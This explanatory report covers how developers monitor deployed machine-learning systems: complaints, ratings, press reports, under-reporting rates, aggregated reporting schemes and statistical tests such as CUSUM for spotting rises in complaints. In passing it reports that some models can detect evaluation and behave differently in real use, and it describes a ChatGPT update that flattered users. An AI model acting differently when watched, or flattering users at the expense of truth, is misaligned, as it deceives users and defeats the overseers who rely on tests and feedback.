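# Monitoring deployed machine-learning systems through complaints, press reports and user behaviour

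## How developers find out that a deployed model is failing

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written by people. Banks use such models to judge loan applications, search companies use them to rank pages, and software firms build chatbots and coding assistants on them. Before release, the developer runs the model on test cases with known answers and counts the mistakes. After release, most of the model's decisions, rankings or replies have no known answers to check them against, so the developer has to use other evidence to judge whether they are any good.

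Engineers call this work post-deployment monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it broadly as any measurement of an AI system once it is in at least partial real use. Software does some of the measuring by logging error messages and response times. Much of the rest depends on people, who complain, post screenshots, write newspaper articles or stop using the product.

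Developers can rarely tell from the raw numbers of complaints, press reports or clicks how much harm a deployed model is doing, because each number also depends on other things. A complaint reaches the developer only if someone noticed a fault, minded it and took the trouble to write, so the number of complaints depends partly on how attentive and how irritated users are. Press coverage also depends on how newsworthy a failure is, and clicks and return visits also depend on how much people like the product.

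### Why tests before release miss failures

Developers test a model under conditions they choose, but users do things the developers did not anticipate. A company may build a chatbot for drafting office emails and find that people ask it about their medication. One participant in the NIST workshops pointed out that developers often do not know whether their users are children or doctors, and that the answer "changes the stakes".

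Chatbots are also hard to test because their output varies from run to run. A chatbot can answer a question well in a test and badly the next day. If it goes badly wrong in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. A service that handles a million conversations a day will still produce about 100 bad ones daily. Rao and colleagues also note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use.

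The world also changes after a model is deployed, and Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) sort these changes into three kinds in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. Here x is what the model receives, such as a patient's scan, and y is the correct answer. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs p(x) changes but the relation p(y | x) between input and answer stays the same, as when a hospital begins to serve older patients. In label shift, the frequency of the answers p(y) changes but the cases behind each answer look the same as before, as when influenza becomes common in winter. In concept drift, the inputs stay the same but the relation p(y | x) changes, as when new medical guidelines change what counts as the right answer.

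Covariate shift changes the inputs, and label shift usually does too, so software can watch for both without knowing the correct answers. Pure concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged. For example, if a recession begins and loan applicants default more often than applicants with the same incomes and histories did last year, the lender would find nothing unusual in the application files.

### Why correct answers are scarce after release

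A shift in the data does not always reduce a model's accuracy, so Dolin and colleagues propose a separate test for performance. Let M₀ be the model's accuracy before deployment, M₁ its accuracy now, and τ the largest drop the hospital will tolerate. The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence is strong enough to reject the hypothesis that M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ. The statistics are fairly ordinary, but nobody can calculate M₁ directly without correct answers for recent cases, and those are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

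Developers often cannot quickly check whether a deployed model's output is right. A bank learns only after months or years whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. For many searches, people do not agree on which page is best. A chatbot's answer to a legal question needs a lawyer to check it, and no company can afford a lawyer for every conversation.

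According to Dolin and colleagues, hospital clinicians mostly check models by hand and sporadically, and may notice a decline only after the model has done significant harm. They also tend to look at average performance, which can hide a decline in a small group of patients. If accuracy falls by 20 percentage points for 5% of patients and stays the same for everyone else, the average drops by only one point. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

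Their paper deals with models that predict or diagnose, but teams that build on chatbot models do not seem better able to tell when a model is failing. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a paper on how practitioners evaluate such products, cites a study of Microsoft teams based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Many of those teams had "no effective methods for evaluating non-deterministic models beyond basic health checks", which show little more than whether the service is up and responding.

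### Complaints, outside reports and behaviour

When developers don't have the correct answers to check a model's outputs against, they rely on three other sources. One is direct feedback, which is whatever users deliberately tell the developer in complaints, bug reports, ratings or survey answers. For example, a loan applicant gives direct feedback when she phones the bank to say that her refusal letter lists a debt she never had.

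An outside report is an account of a failure that reaches the developer through the press, social media, researchers, courts or a public incident database. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan et al., 2019) mentions a search engine that drew such reports because it showed adverts for arrest records when people searched for names given mostly to African American babies, but not for other names.

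An implicit signal is behaviour that the company records without asking the user for feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question three times in different words and then closes the window probably did not get a useful answer.

Any of these signals is more informative when the developer can compare two versions of the system. In an A/B test, the developer gives a new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with users of the old one over the same period. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be explained by chance suggests that the new version caused it. In a staged rollout, the developer releases a change to a small share of users first and widens the release if no problems appear. If problems do appear, the developer can return users to an earlier version, which is called a rollback. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative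 AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined severe incidents and found that Microsoft engineers used rollback to resolve 15.2% of them.

A/B tests and staged rollouts overlap but have different purposes. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's engineering guidance, describes a first small release (a "canary") as effectively an A/B test. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) treats A/B tests as a way to judge a feature, with one analysis at a fixed end date, and staged rollouts as a way to release it, with statistics that allow repeated checks as the data come in.

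Releasing a new version to a small share of traffic first limits the number of requests that fail if it is faulty. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it handles. If it handles only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail (0.05 × 0.20), compared with 20% if it handles all the traffic. The lower overall rate also makes the fault hard to spot in the overall figures, so engineers have to break them down by version.

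These methods were developed for ordinary software and fit models imperfectly. A wrong answer from a model does not come with the error code that a failed request usually returns. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) raises a further problem with drifting inputs. The developer has to compare the two versions while the inputs are changing, and the drift may have corrupted the new version, which was built in response to it.

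OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, checks an update in several ways before general release. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* lists evaluations on fixed datasets, hands-on trials by internal experts, and A/B tests. The company describes its dataset evaluations as a proxy for usefulness. A proxy is a quantity that one measures because one cannot measure the quantity of interest directly, and nearly everything that a developer can observe about a deployed model is a proxy.

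### Failure, dissatisfaction and harm

A system fails when it behaves in a way its developer did not intend. A user is dissatisfied when they dislike the result. Harm is damage to someone's interests, whether or not they notice it, and it can affect people who don't use the system. Each of these can easily occur without the others, although everyday talk about "problems" with a model doesn't distinguish them.

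| Case | Example | Has the system failed? | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed and complaining | A loan model refuses a sound applicant because of another person's debt, and she disputes it | Yes | A complaint |
| Harmed and silent | The same error hits an applicant who assumes that the bank had good reason | Yes | Nothing |
| Harmed and pleased | A chatbot praises a ruinous business plan, and its owner is delighted | Yes, if the developer intended honest advice | A high rating |
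| Unharmed and complaining | A search engine moves a button, and a regular user is annoyed | No | A complaint |

A complaint count gives equal weight to the wronged applicant and the man who misses his button, and it leaves out everyone else in the table. People who are harmed stay silent for many reasons, most obviously because they do not know about the harm. Pleased users are even harder to account for, because their ratings make a failing model look better. For example, the blogger Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that users in an A/B test seemed to like a ChatGPT update that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them at the expense of truth or their own interests.

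A model can also cause harm while working as its developer intended. If a lender wants its model to charge more in certain districts and the model does so, comparing the model's behaviour with the lender's intentions would not reveal the harm.

### How developers learn of trouble in practice

The best-known evidence comes from 2018, when Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 large companies, then surveyed a broader group of 267. They asked about fairness, which they explained, when asked, as a matter of systems performing differently for different groups in undesirable ways. Interviewees often reported that their teams did not discover serious fairness problems until customers complained or the press reported them. An engineer who worked on image classification said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

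In the survey, 51% of respondents said it was at least "very" accurate that their teams often discovered serious issues only after deployment, despite running user studies. This figure does not show what share of the issues came to light through complaints or the press. The interviews suggest why the studies missed so much. One chatbot researcher could recruit only eight or ten participants at a time. A developer of an image captioner said customers had complained that the system recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major celebrities from others. Nobody on the team knew what the misidentified celebrities looked like, so the team could hardly have written a test for the problem.

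Interviewees on these teams struggled to tell whether a complaint was a one-off or a symptom of a systematic problem, and 62% of the survey respondents who were asked said that tools for finding further instances would be at least "very" useful. Even among respondents whose teams had found no fairness issues, 80% suspected that there might be some they had missed.

This study may overstate the role of the press, because Holstein and colleagues recruited interviewees partly by searching for news articles about biased products and contacting the teams behind them. Teams that had been through a scandal were therefore more likely to be in the sample. The study is good evidence that developers do learn of serious faults from the press, but not a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

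A more recent survey, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), covered 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Of these, 70% had met problems in running systems and 77% monitored their systems. Of the whole sample, 47% used automated monitoring, 19% monitored manually, only 9% relied on user feedback, and 2% combined methods.

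Most of the conflict between the two studies arises because they asked about different things. Naveed and colleagues asked how people monitor, not what first alerted them to a given fault. Their respondents also had other faults in mind. Slow responses made up 25% of the reported issues and infrastructure trouble 14%, both of which software detects well, while fairness violations made up 8%. The sample is small and uneven (35% of respondents lived in Pakistan, and two thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer), so the exact percentages are not very reliable. For 60% of respondents, finding and fixing a problem took two days or less, but this estimate excludes problems that nobody has found.

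Chen and colleagues analysed Microsoft's incident database from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers or customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI cloud services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. Automated monitors found the rest. A typical monitor in the study raised an incident when more than 4% of requests had failed over the past hour. Such a monitor cannot detect what Chen and colleagues call invalid inference, where the model runs without error but returns something useless or inappropriate. Users often reported these cases. Invalid inference accounted for 14.5% of the severe incidents. Immaturity also explains part of the gap between generative-AI and other services, since 45.9% of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview. Of the human reports, 6.6% were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of the monitors' alerts.

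Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents an extreme case, a personal assistant built on language models that ran on a single computer and had 4,286 automated tests. In one incident, an error page leaked into the material the model was summarising. The model turned it into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models) and sent this to the user as a routine digest, while every test passed. Over eight weeks Wu recorded 22 incidents, which went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures. The case shows that fluent prose can hide a fault until somebody reads it sceptically, but the 70% figure does not measure how well automated checks work in general, because Wu counted only incidents that the checks had missed for some time.

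If people catch what monitors miss, one would like to know how well developers understand the people. Rao and colleagues looked into the state of the whole field. Their report, which NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025: one for 33 specialists from federal agencies, one for 26 from outside government, and a larger one with 157 attendees. About 200 outside experts took part in all. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements, and extracts from the papers, into six categories of monitoring:

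- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays up and consistent
- human factors: how people and the system interact, and whether its output is good and transparent
- security: where attack or misuse is possible
- compliance: whether the system follows laws and rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

Human factors had the widest range of difficulties. Experts said that developers know too little about who users are, what they intend and how they behave, and that there is little research on how people and systems influence each other. They also said that usage data go unexamined and that gathering feedback burdens everyone involved. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the area. That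 reading is plausible, but a tally of themes depends on how finely the reviewers divided them, and the problems experts brought up may not be the ones that do the most damage.

In May 2026, NIST held another workshop, this one on managing AI incidents, with more than 400 participants. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists monitoring, evidence collection and the sharing of incident information as future work.

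## Collecting complaints and ratings from users

Most large services gather direct feedback through more than one channel. A chatbot may have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, a command for reporting bugs, an occasional survey and a support desk. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans will usually have a complaints office and an appeals procedure. The table is a rough guide to what each channel yields. Its last column is the least certain, since few companies publish figures on who complains.

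| Channel | What the developer gets | What it costs the user | Who tends to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs buttons | A verdict on one reply, sometimes with a reason | A click | A small minority, often with strong feelings |
| Bug command | A description, the conversation and technical details | A minute or so, and some privacy | Regular and technical users |
| Support ticket | The customer's own account of the problem | Several minutes, then a wait | Paying customers and people who have lost something |
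| Appeal | A disputed decision, the case file and a second judgement | Hours, and often documents | People who know of the decision and think they can win |
| Survey | A general opinion of a session or product | Seconds or minutes, at a moment the company picks | People who don't mind the interruption |

### Ratings

Users rarely press a thumbs button, even though it takes almost no effort. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines the logs of a coding assistant used by Google's own engineers. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, a random sample of 372 regular users sent it about 36,000 messages. They rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%, and only 2% of conversations contained a rating. The paper attributes this to motivation, since an engineer in the middle of a task has little reason to stop and grade the assistant.

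Users of other systems have given ratings far more often. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) covers the first three and a half months after Meta put its BlenderBot 3 chatbot on a public website in August 2022. In that time, 31% of users gave at least one rating, 19% of conversations contained a rating, and users rated about 4.5% of the bot's messages. These users had come to try out an experimental bot and had agreed to share their conversations for research, so they were probably more willing to rate it than people using a system for work. In the Alexa Prize, a contest for bots that chat through Amazon's voice assistant, users scored fewer than half of the conversations, according to *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018). Each score covered a whole conversation, so a team could tell from a low score that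 something had gone wrong, but not where.

A small sample of ratings can be useful, provided that satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to give them. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that dissatisfied users rate more often, which can greatly affect the average. If 83% of users are satisfied, but a dissatisfied user is 9.5 times as likely to leave a rating as a satisfied one, only 34% of the ratings will be positive, because 0.83 / (0.83 + 9.5 × 0.17) ≈ 0.34. Morandi and Viswanathan give these two percentages for a real language-model product, although the 83% seems to come from their own correction method and not from an independent check.

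Complaints don't always outnumber praise. BlenderBot's users gave thumbs up and thumbs down about equally often, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of ratings for Anthropic's chatbot Claude were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. Nobody can tell from these numbers alone whether users in general were more or less happy than those who left ratings. The paper warns against comparing the share of positive ratings with ordinary traffic but treats trends within the ratings as informative, which is reasonable as long as the mix of people who rate stays about the same.

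A developer also can't learn from a thumbs-down alone why the user was dissatisfied. Netflix users heavily criticised its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as too coarse and often asked for five stars instead, according to *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (2020). Five stars would show how strongly a viewer feels, but not why. A short menu of reasons seems more useful for finding faults. BlenderBot offered one after a thumbs-down, letting the user mark the message as off topic, nonsensical, inappropriate or bad in some other way.

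### Bug commands, surveys, tickets and appeals

A bug command takes more effort and gives engineers much more information. In autumn 2025, after public complaints that OpenAI's coding assistant Codex had got worse, its team rebuilt the assistant's `/feedback` command. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) explains that users could now choose a category (bug, good result, bad result or other) and add free text, while engineers could trace the conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. The team also publicised the command to get enough reports to spot an anomaly on any one group of machines. Soon its engineers were sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

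The Codex team at first saw no evidence of a fault in its own use of the product or in its main metrics. Similarly, Anthropic's staff use and tests did not at first reproduce the faults behind users' reports about its assistant Claude Code. In both cases the reports led engineers to real faults, so a developer who waits for internal confirmation before reading complaints may find faults too late.

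Claude Code also uses a pop-up survey to ask users how Claude is doing this session. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, the survey records only the rating. Anthropic could learn from low ratings that users were unhappy, but it would have no conversation to examine, so a second question may follow, asking whether the company can look at the transcript.

Customers write support tickets in their own words, so they can describe things that no feedback button covers, such as lost money or a problem that built up over weeks. However, they often leave out the exact input and output that an engineer needs to reproduce the fault.

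Appeals are the only one of these channels that regularly produces something close to a correct answer. When a loan officer re-examines a refusal and reverses it, the bank learns that an informed person disagreed with the model about that applicant. But only refused applicants appeal, so a lender that relied on appeals alone would learn nothing about wrongful approvals.

### How a harm becomes a report

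A genuine report comes at the end of a chain of events, and each link has its own probability. Mistaken reports come on top. The expected number of reports is therefore

reports = N × h × n × b × r + m

where N is the number of people exposed, h the share of them who come to harm, n the chance that a harmed person notices, b the chance that someone who notices blames the system, r the chance that someone who blames it files a report, and m the number of mistaken reports.

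A hypothetical tax chatbot has a million users and two faults. One makes it overlook a deduction, so 5,000 people pay too much tax (harm A). Of these, 40% notice, half of those blame the chatbot, and 3% of those who blame it report the problem. Ignoring mistaken reports, the company receives 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 30 reports. The other fault makes the chatbot delete the saved tax returns of 500 people (harm B). All of them recognise what has happened and 20% report it, so the company receives 100 reports.

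A developer who ranks faults by complaints will fix the deletions first, although the overlooked deduction harms ten times as many people. That order may be right if losing a tax return is bad enough, but the developer can't establish that by counting complaints. The counts would also change if the company moved the report button to a more prominent place. If that raised r for Harm A from 3% to 6%, reports would double to 60 with no change in the harm.

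Mistaken reports can easily outnumber genuine reports of a rare harm. If one in 10,000 unharmed users wrongly complains that the chatbot missed a deduction, the company gets about 100 mistaken reports in addition to the 30 genuine ones.

The BlenderBot data allow a rough check on these links. Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers vote on the quality of each message in samples of the conversations. The crowdworkers considered 16.9% of the bot's messages bad, whereas users gave a thumbs-down to only about 2%, and the crowdworkers considered about half of the messages users had marked down good. These figures imply that users flagged about 6% of the messages that crowdworkers would have called bad.

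For offensive content the gap was wider. Crowdworkers judged 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate, but users flagged only 0.1%, and crowdworkers thought 45.8% of those flagged messages were good. Some of these flags may reflect disagreement rather than error, since a crowdworker does not know what a particular user found hurtful. Even so, a developer who used the flags to count offensive messages would have underestimated the total by about a factor of ten and been wrong about many individual messages.

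### Under-reporting in medicine

The best measurements of under-reporting concern the side effects of drugs. Many countries run schemes that collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and others. Researchers can check such a scheme by looking intensively for side effects in a group of patients and then counting how many of those side effects had been reported.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies of this kind from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, so about one side effect in 17 reached the scheme, and the middle half of the rates ranged from 82% to 98%. Most of the more serious side effects typically went unreported too. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was 95% for the more serious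 ones.

Even dramatic drug reactions often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a later review, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and its monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them.

In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, a survey of health professionals, 78% of 55 respondents who had never reported a side effect said they would have done so if they had ever recognised one. This suggests that the main obstacle for them was recognising side effects. Among all 132 respondents, 38% admitted that they had not always reported the side effects they did recognise. That figure is probably too low, because people may overstate their own diligence. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and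 Pharmacists*, a review from April 2026, still describes under-reporting as a recurrent finding across settings.

Applying the 94% to chatbots would be a mistake. Clinicians know which drug a patient took and are trained in what to look for, whereas a chatbot user may have neither advantage, although the report button is easier to reach. The spread of the estimates matters more. If a scheme receives 30 genuine reports, an under-reporting rate of 82% implies about 170 cases, a rate of 94% implies 500, and a rate of 98% implies 1,500. No standard multiplier exists, so a developer who wants the true number has to measure it separately.

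### Who is missing from the reports

Under-reporting would do less damage if it thinned out all complaints evenly. In practice, some groups of people are almost absent.

A rejected loan applicant cannot see that the bank approved other people with the same income and history, so she may have no reason to suspect the bank's model. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) mention research on users who audit algorithms, which similarly found that participants were unsure whether to call an algorithm's behaviour harmful when they did not know what others had experienced.

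Many people affected by a system do not use it. A patient whose doctor writes up appointments with an AI tool has no account with the toolmaker, and so has no feedback button to press. The same is true of someone whose partner has spent two weeks talking to a chatbot that calls the partner a "chosen one". Dai and colleagues give this as an example of a report worth collecting.

Some users do not know that they can give feedback. In *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 16 people described what they do when a chatbot gets something wrong. Five had little experience of using chatbots for complicated tasks, and some of these said they had not known feedback was possible, or that ChatGPT had never asked for it. The experienced users knew they could give feedback, but many retyped the request, tried another company's chatbot or did the work themselves instead. One study of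 16 people can't establish how common this lack of awareness is, but if it is common, complaints come disproportionately from experienced users, who may run into different faults from beginners.

Harm that appears late is hard to report through a channel built around single replies. A programmer may discover after three months that code written by an assistant has a security hole. By then the conversation may have been deleted. Anthropic keeps Claude Code data for 30 days if a consumer has not allowed its use in training, and Claude Code stores transcripts on the user's computer for 30 days by default. Psychological harm can also build up gradually, with no single message that the user would think to rate.

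### Aggregated individual reporting

In a 2025 paper, revised in June 2026, Dai and colleagues propose a more systematic way to collect complaints, which they call aggregated individual reporting (AIR). In an AIR scheme, people affected by one particular system report specific experiences. The organisation running the scheme combines these reports over time to find out how the system behaves, and acts if the combined reports meet some condition.

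The scheme can be run by the developer, by an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, or by an outsider, such as a government agency or a charity. A developer knows when each update went out and can roll it back, though it can also define the scheme narrowly or ignore the results. A hospital cannot change a supplier's product, but it can change how its staff use it and press the supplier for a fix. An outsider can bring in lawyers and journalists, but it usually sees little beyond the reports and may run out of money.

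The most developed of Dai and colleagues' four cases is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US health agencies run. Each report names the vaccine, the adverse event and some details about the patient, and the agencies investigate when an event is reported unusually often after a particular vaccine. During the COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Researchers who later analysed the VAERS reports found that the added risk seemed to be limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have used VAERS to confirm this sooner by breaking the reports down by demographic group from the start.

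Their loan example is hypothetical. A charity invites everyone who applied to a certain bank to report suspected discrimination and to give demographic details. One refusal proves nothing, but if Black applicants with sound finances account for a disproportionate share of the reports, the charity has grounds to investigate and perhaps to begin a legal case. (Deciding what counts as disproportionate takes a statistical test.)

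The third case comes from a real hospital system, where clinicians commented on an AI scribe, a tool that drafts notes of appointments. The researchers had the clinicians' comments, the scribe's text and its edit history. They grouped past comments by subject and found types of error that might endanger patients. If the scribe often made mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule, for example, the hospital could warn its clinicians and tell the supplier. In the last case, which is speculative, OpenAI collects transcripts and comments from ChatGPT users and rolls back a model when the reports show widespread dangerous flattery.

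In a bug bounty, by contrast, a company pays outsiders, often skilled ones, to find specific faults, and it usually deals with each fault separately. Someone who reports a refused loan has not found a bug, and no company would pay for the report, but it becomes valuable when 300 similar applicants report the same thing.

Resolving each complaint individually can distract an organisation from patterns across complaints. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Dai and colleagues note that academics have found troubling trends in the pooled complaints, but say they know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted.

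The case for AIR is plausible but has little direct evidence. Dai and colleagues know of no such scheme in mainstream use for an AI system. VAERS concerns vaccines, the loan and ChatGPT cases are hypothetical, and the hospital work is preliminary. The Codex investigation is probably the closest real example. The team collected reports from ordinary users, looked for trends in them and changed the product in response to some. But the investigation lasted only one week, the company was investigating itself, and outsiders could not check what it left out.

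### Burden, false reports and privacy

Every extra question on a form reduces the number of reports. Rao and colleagues list the burden on users among the open questions in monitoring. The most obvious remedy is for software to attach the version, time and conversation automatically, as the Codex team did, so that the user only has to say what was wrong. *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* reports that some users of Google's voice assistant wanted it to ask for feedback unprompted. People have little reason to send more feedback to a company that never replies. The same paper recommends confirming to users that their feedback has had some effect.

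Better tools may also help people explain themselves. Several of Sharma and colleagues' interviewees could tell that an answer was wrong but struggled to say why. The researchers built a chatbot interface with six feedback aids and had 20 people use both it and ordinary ChatGPT. People gave more and better feedback with the aids. However, they were giving feedback to the chatbot during a task, and study participants have more patience than most users, so the gain in a real product might be smaller.

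Open channels also attract false reports. Dai and colleagues mention review bombing, in which a crowd floods a product with bad ratings, often over an unrelated grievance. To filter out unreliable raters, Xu and colleagues trained a model on the ratings, compared its predictions with each user's ratings, and discarded the feedback of users who disagreed with it too often. A new classifier trained on the remaining feedback told good messages from bad with 82.0% accuracy, up from 80.7%. The gain is small, and the filter may throw out the reports that a developer most needs, because a user who sees a fault that affects few other people will also disagree with the model.

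Checking reports is safer than excluding the people who send them. A developer can require each report to refer to a logged interaction, limit how many reports one account can file, and have staff verify a random sample. Paying for accurate reports would encourage people to take part, but it might also attract people who care mainly about the money.

Coordinated complaints can be made in good faith, so a company that deletes them automatically would lose legitimate ones. Dai and colleagues describe FairFare, a system that pooled ride-hailing drivers' pay data and helped the drivers organise and win legislation.

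Privacy is the hardest of the three problems, because the details that make a report useful are often the ones people least want to send. Anthropic's arrangements for Claude Code are one compromise. The `/feedback` command sends the full conversation, including code, and the company keeps it for five years. After the survey, Anthropic receives a transcript only if the user selects "Yes", and it keeps the transcript for up to six months and doesn't train models on it. Software removes recognisable passwords for other services (API keys and tokens) before the upload, but leaves source code and file contents unchanged.

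Organisations can switch these channels off, and those whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain data are never asked for a transcript. This protects them but skews the evidence. Firms with the most sensitive work are probably the most likely to opt out, so engineers will have the fewest transcripts from some of the places where a failure could do the most damage.

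## Testing whether a rise in complaints is real

If a chatbot company usually receives 200 reports a day and one day receives 245, the extra 45 may come from a new fault, new users, a news story or chance. To tell which, the company needs a baseline, which is the number of reports it would expect without a new fault and how much that number usually varies.

### Setting the baseline

The easiest correction is to divide complaints by the number of users. If a million people use the chatbot each day and 200 of them send a report, the rate is 2 per 10,000. If the number of users rises to 1.2 million, the company should expect 240 reports at that rate, so 245 is unremarkable. People also use office software less at weekends, so it makes sense to compare a Monday with earlier Mondays.

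Launches are harder to correct for, because a company has few of them and each is different. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed posts in a large online forum for ChatGPT users. The forum averaged 125 posts a day over three years, but about 700 a day in the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Complaints about GPT-5, the removal of its predecessor or missing conversations made up 27% of that week's posts. Compared with an ordinary week, almost every kind of post would have seemed to surge, so the weeks after earlier launches make a fairer comparison.

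Dividing complaints by the number of users can also mislead. Posts in the forum did not grow with the number of subscribers, so posts per subscriber would have fallen even if ChatGPT had not improved.

Publicity is the hardest factor to account for, because it changes how many people notice a fault and how many report it. A news story about chatbots giving bad tax advice could double the number of complaints about it even if the advice hasn't changed. The analyst can at least check whether the rise began before the story came out.

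Tests for a rise in complaints detect change, so they cannot reveal a harm that has been there all along. If the chatbot has given dangerous advice since its first day, the usual 200 complaints already include some about that advice. A company can therefore pass every test while doing a great deal of harm at a steady rate.

### How unusual is 245?

If users report independently, the daily count roughly follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. For a baseline of 200 complaints a day, the standard deviation is √200 ≈ 14.1, so a count of 245 is 45 / 14.1 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations above the baseline. Chance alone would produce a count that high on about one day in 1,000.

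In practice, users prompt one another to report faults, for example by posting a screenshot of a bad answer that others recognise. Suppose each person who spots a fault prompts three others to report it, so that reports arrive in fours. The company still averages 200 a day, but these come from 50 independent groups of four. The variance is 50 × 4² = 800, four times as large as before, and the standard deviation is 28.3. A day with 245 reports is then only 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and a count at least that high occurs by chance on about one day in 18.

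The company can estimate the real variance from its own records, after adjusting past days for users and weekdays. It should leave out days with known faults, since these would inflate the variance and make the next fault harder to see. Faults that nobody noticed will stay in the records, so the estimate is never entirely clean. (In 2025 Anthropic had difficulty telling reports of real faults from normal variation.)

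### Checking every day

If a company checks its complaint count once and finds it three standard deviations from the mean, that is fairly good evidence of a change. Checking every day makes a false alarm much more likely. According to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the statistical software company SigmaXL, a chart with limits three standard deviations either side of the mean gives a false alarm about once in 370 checks. With daily checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 63%. If the company charts 50 categories of complaint separately, it should expect a false alarm about once a week.

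Wider limits would reduce the false alarms, but they would also hide small, lasting rises. If a fault raises the average from 200 to 228 reports a day, hardly any single day will look strange, although a month of such days would be very strange. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) rule, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, deals with this by adding up the evidence from successive days. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives it as

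Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + (Xₙ − μ₀) − k), with C₀ = 0

where Xₙ is the count on day n, μ₀ is the baseline and k is an allowance that the analyst subtracts each day. The analyst raises an alarm when Cₙ exceeds a threshold h. Without the allowance, the total would wander further and further from zero even if nothing had changed. The reset to zero discards old evidence that all was well, which would otherwise offset the first signs of trouble. The best choice of k is half the rise that one wants to detect.

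In the run below, the baseline is 200, the standard deviation is 28 and the company wants to detect a rise of 28. It therefore sets k at 14 and h at 99, which is about 3.5 standard deviations.

| Day | Reports | Reports − 200 − 14 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 190 | −24 | 0 |
| 3 | 230 | +16 | 16 |
| 4 | 245 | +31 | 47 |
| 5 | 205 | −9 | 38 |
| 6 | 240 | +26 | 64 |
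| 7 | 235 | +21 | 85 |
| 8 | 230 | +16 | 101 (alarm) |

No day in the table comes near 284, the three-standard-deviation limit, but the total passes 99 on day 8. The estimated start of the trouble is day 3, the day after the total was last at zero. Engineers can then look for anything that changed around that date.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. The figures below apply to k = 0.5 standard deviations and independent days. The thresholds come from Bourazas, and the delays come from an approximation he gives.

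| Threshold h, in standard deviations | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 50 | 4.8 |
| 3.5 | 200 | 7.4 |
| 5.1 | 1,000 | 10.5 |

The longer wait is worthwhile for small faults, since moving from the first row to the last makes false alarms 20 times rarer and delays detection by less than six days. A company that waited for a single day three standard deviations above the baseline would take about 44 days on average to detect the same rise. But the single-day rule catches a large, sudden jump immediately, and Bourazas notes that practitioners often run both. For a dangerous fault, even five days may be too long, and a company would do better to read every report of one than to wait for a total to build up.

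Counts of rare complaints are too small to follow a bell curve, so they need a Poisson version of the rule. If a complaint usually arrives once a day and the company wants to detect a doubling, this version subtracts 1 / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 from each day's count.

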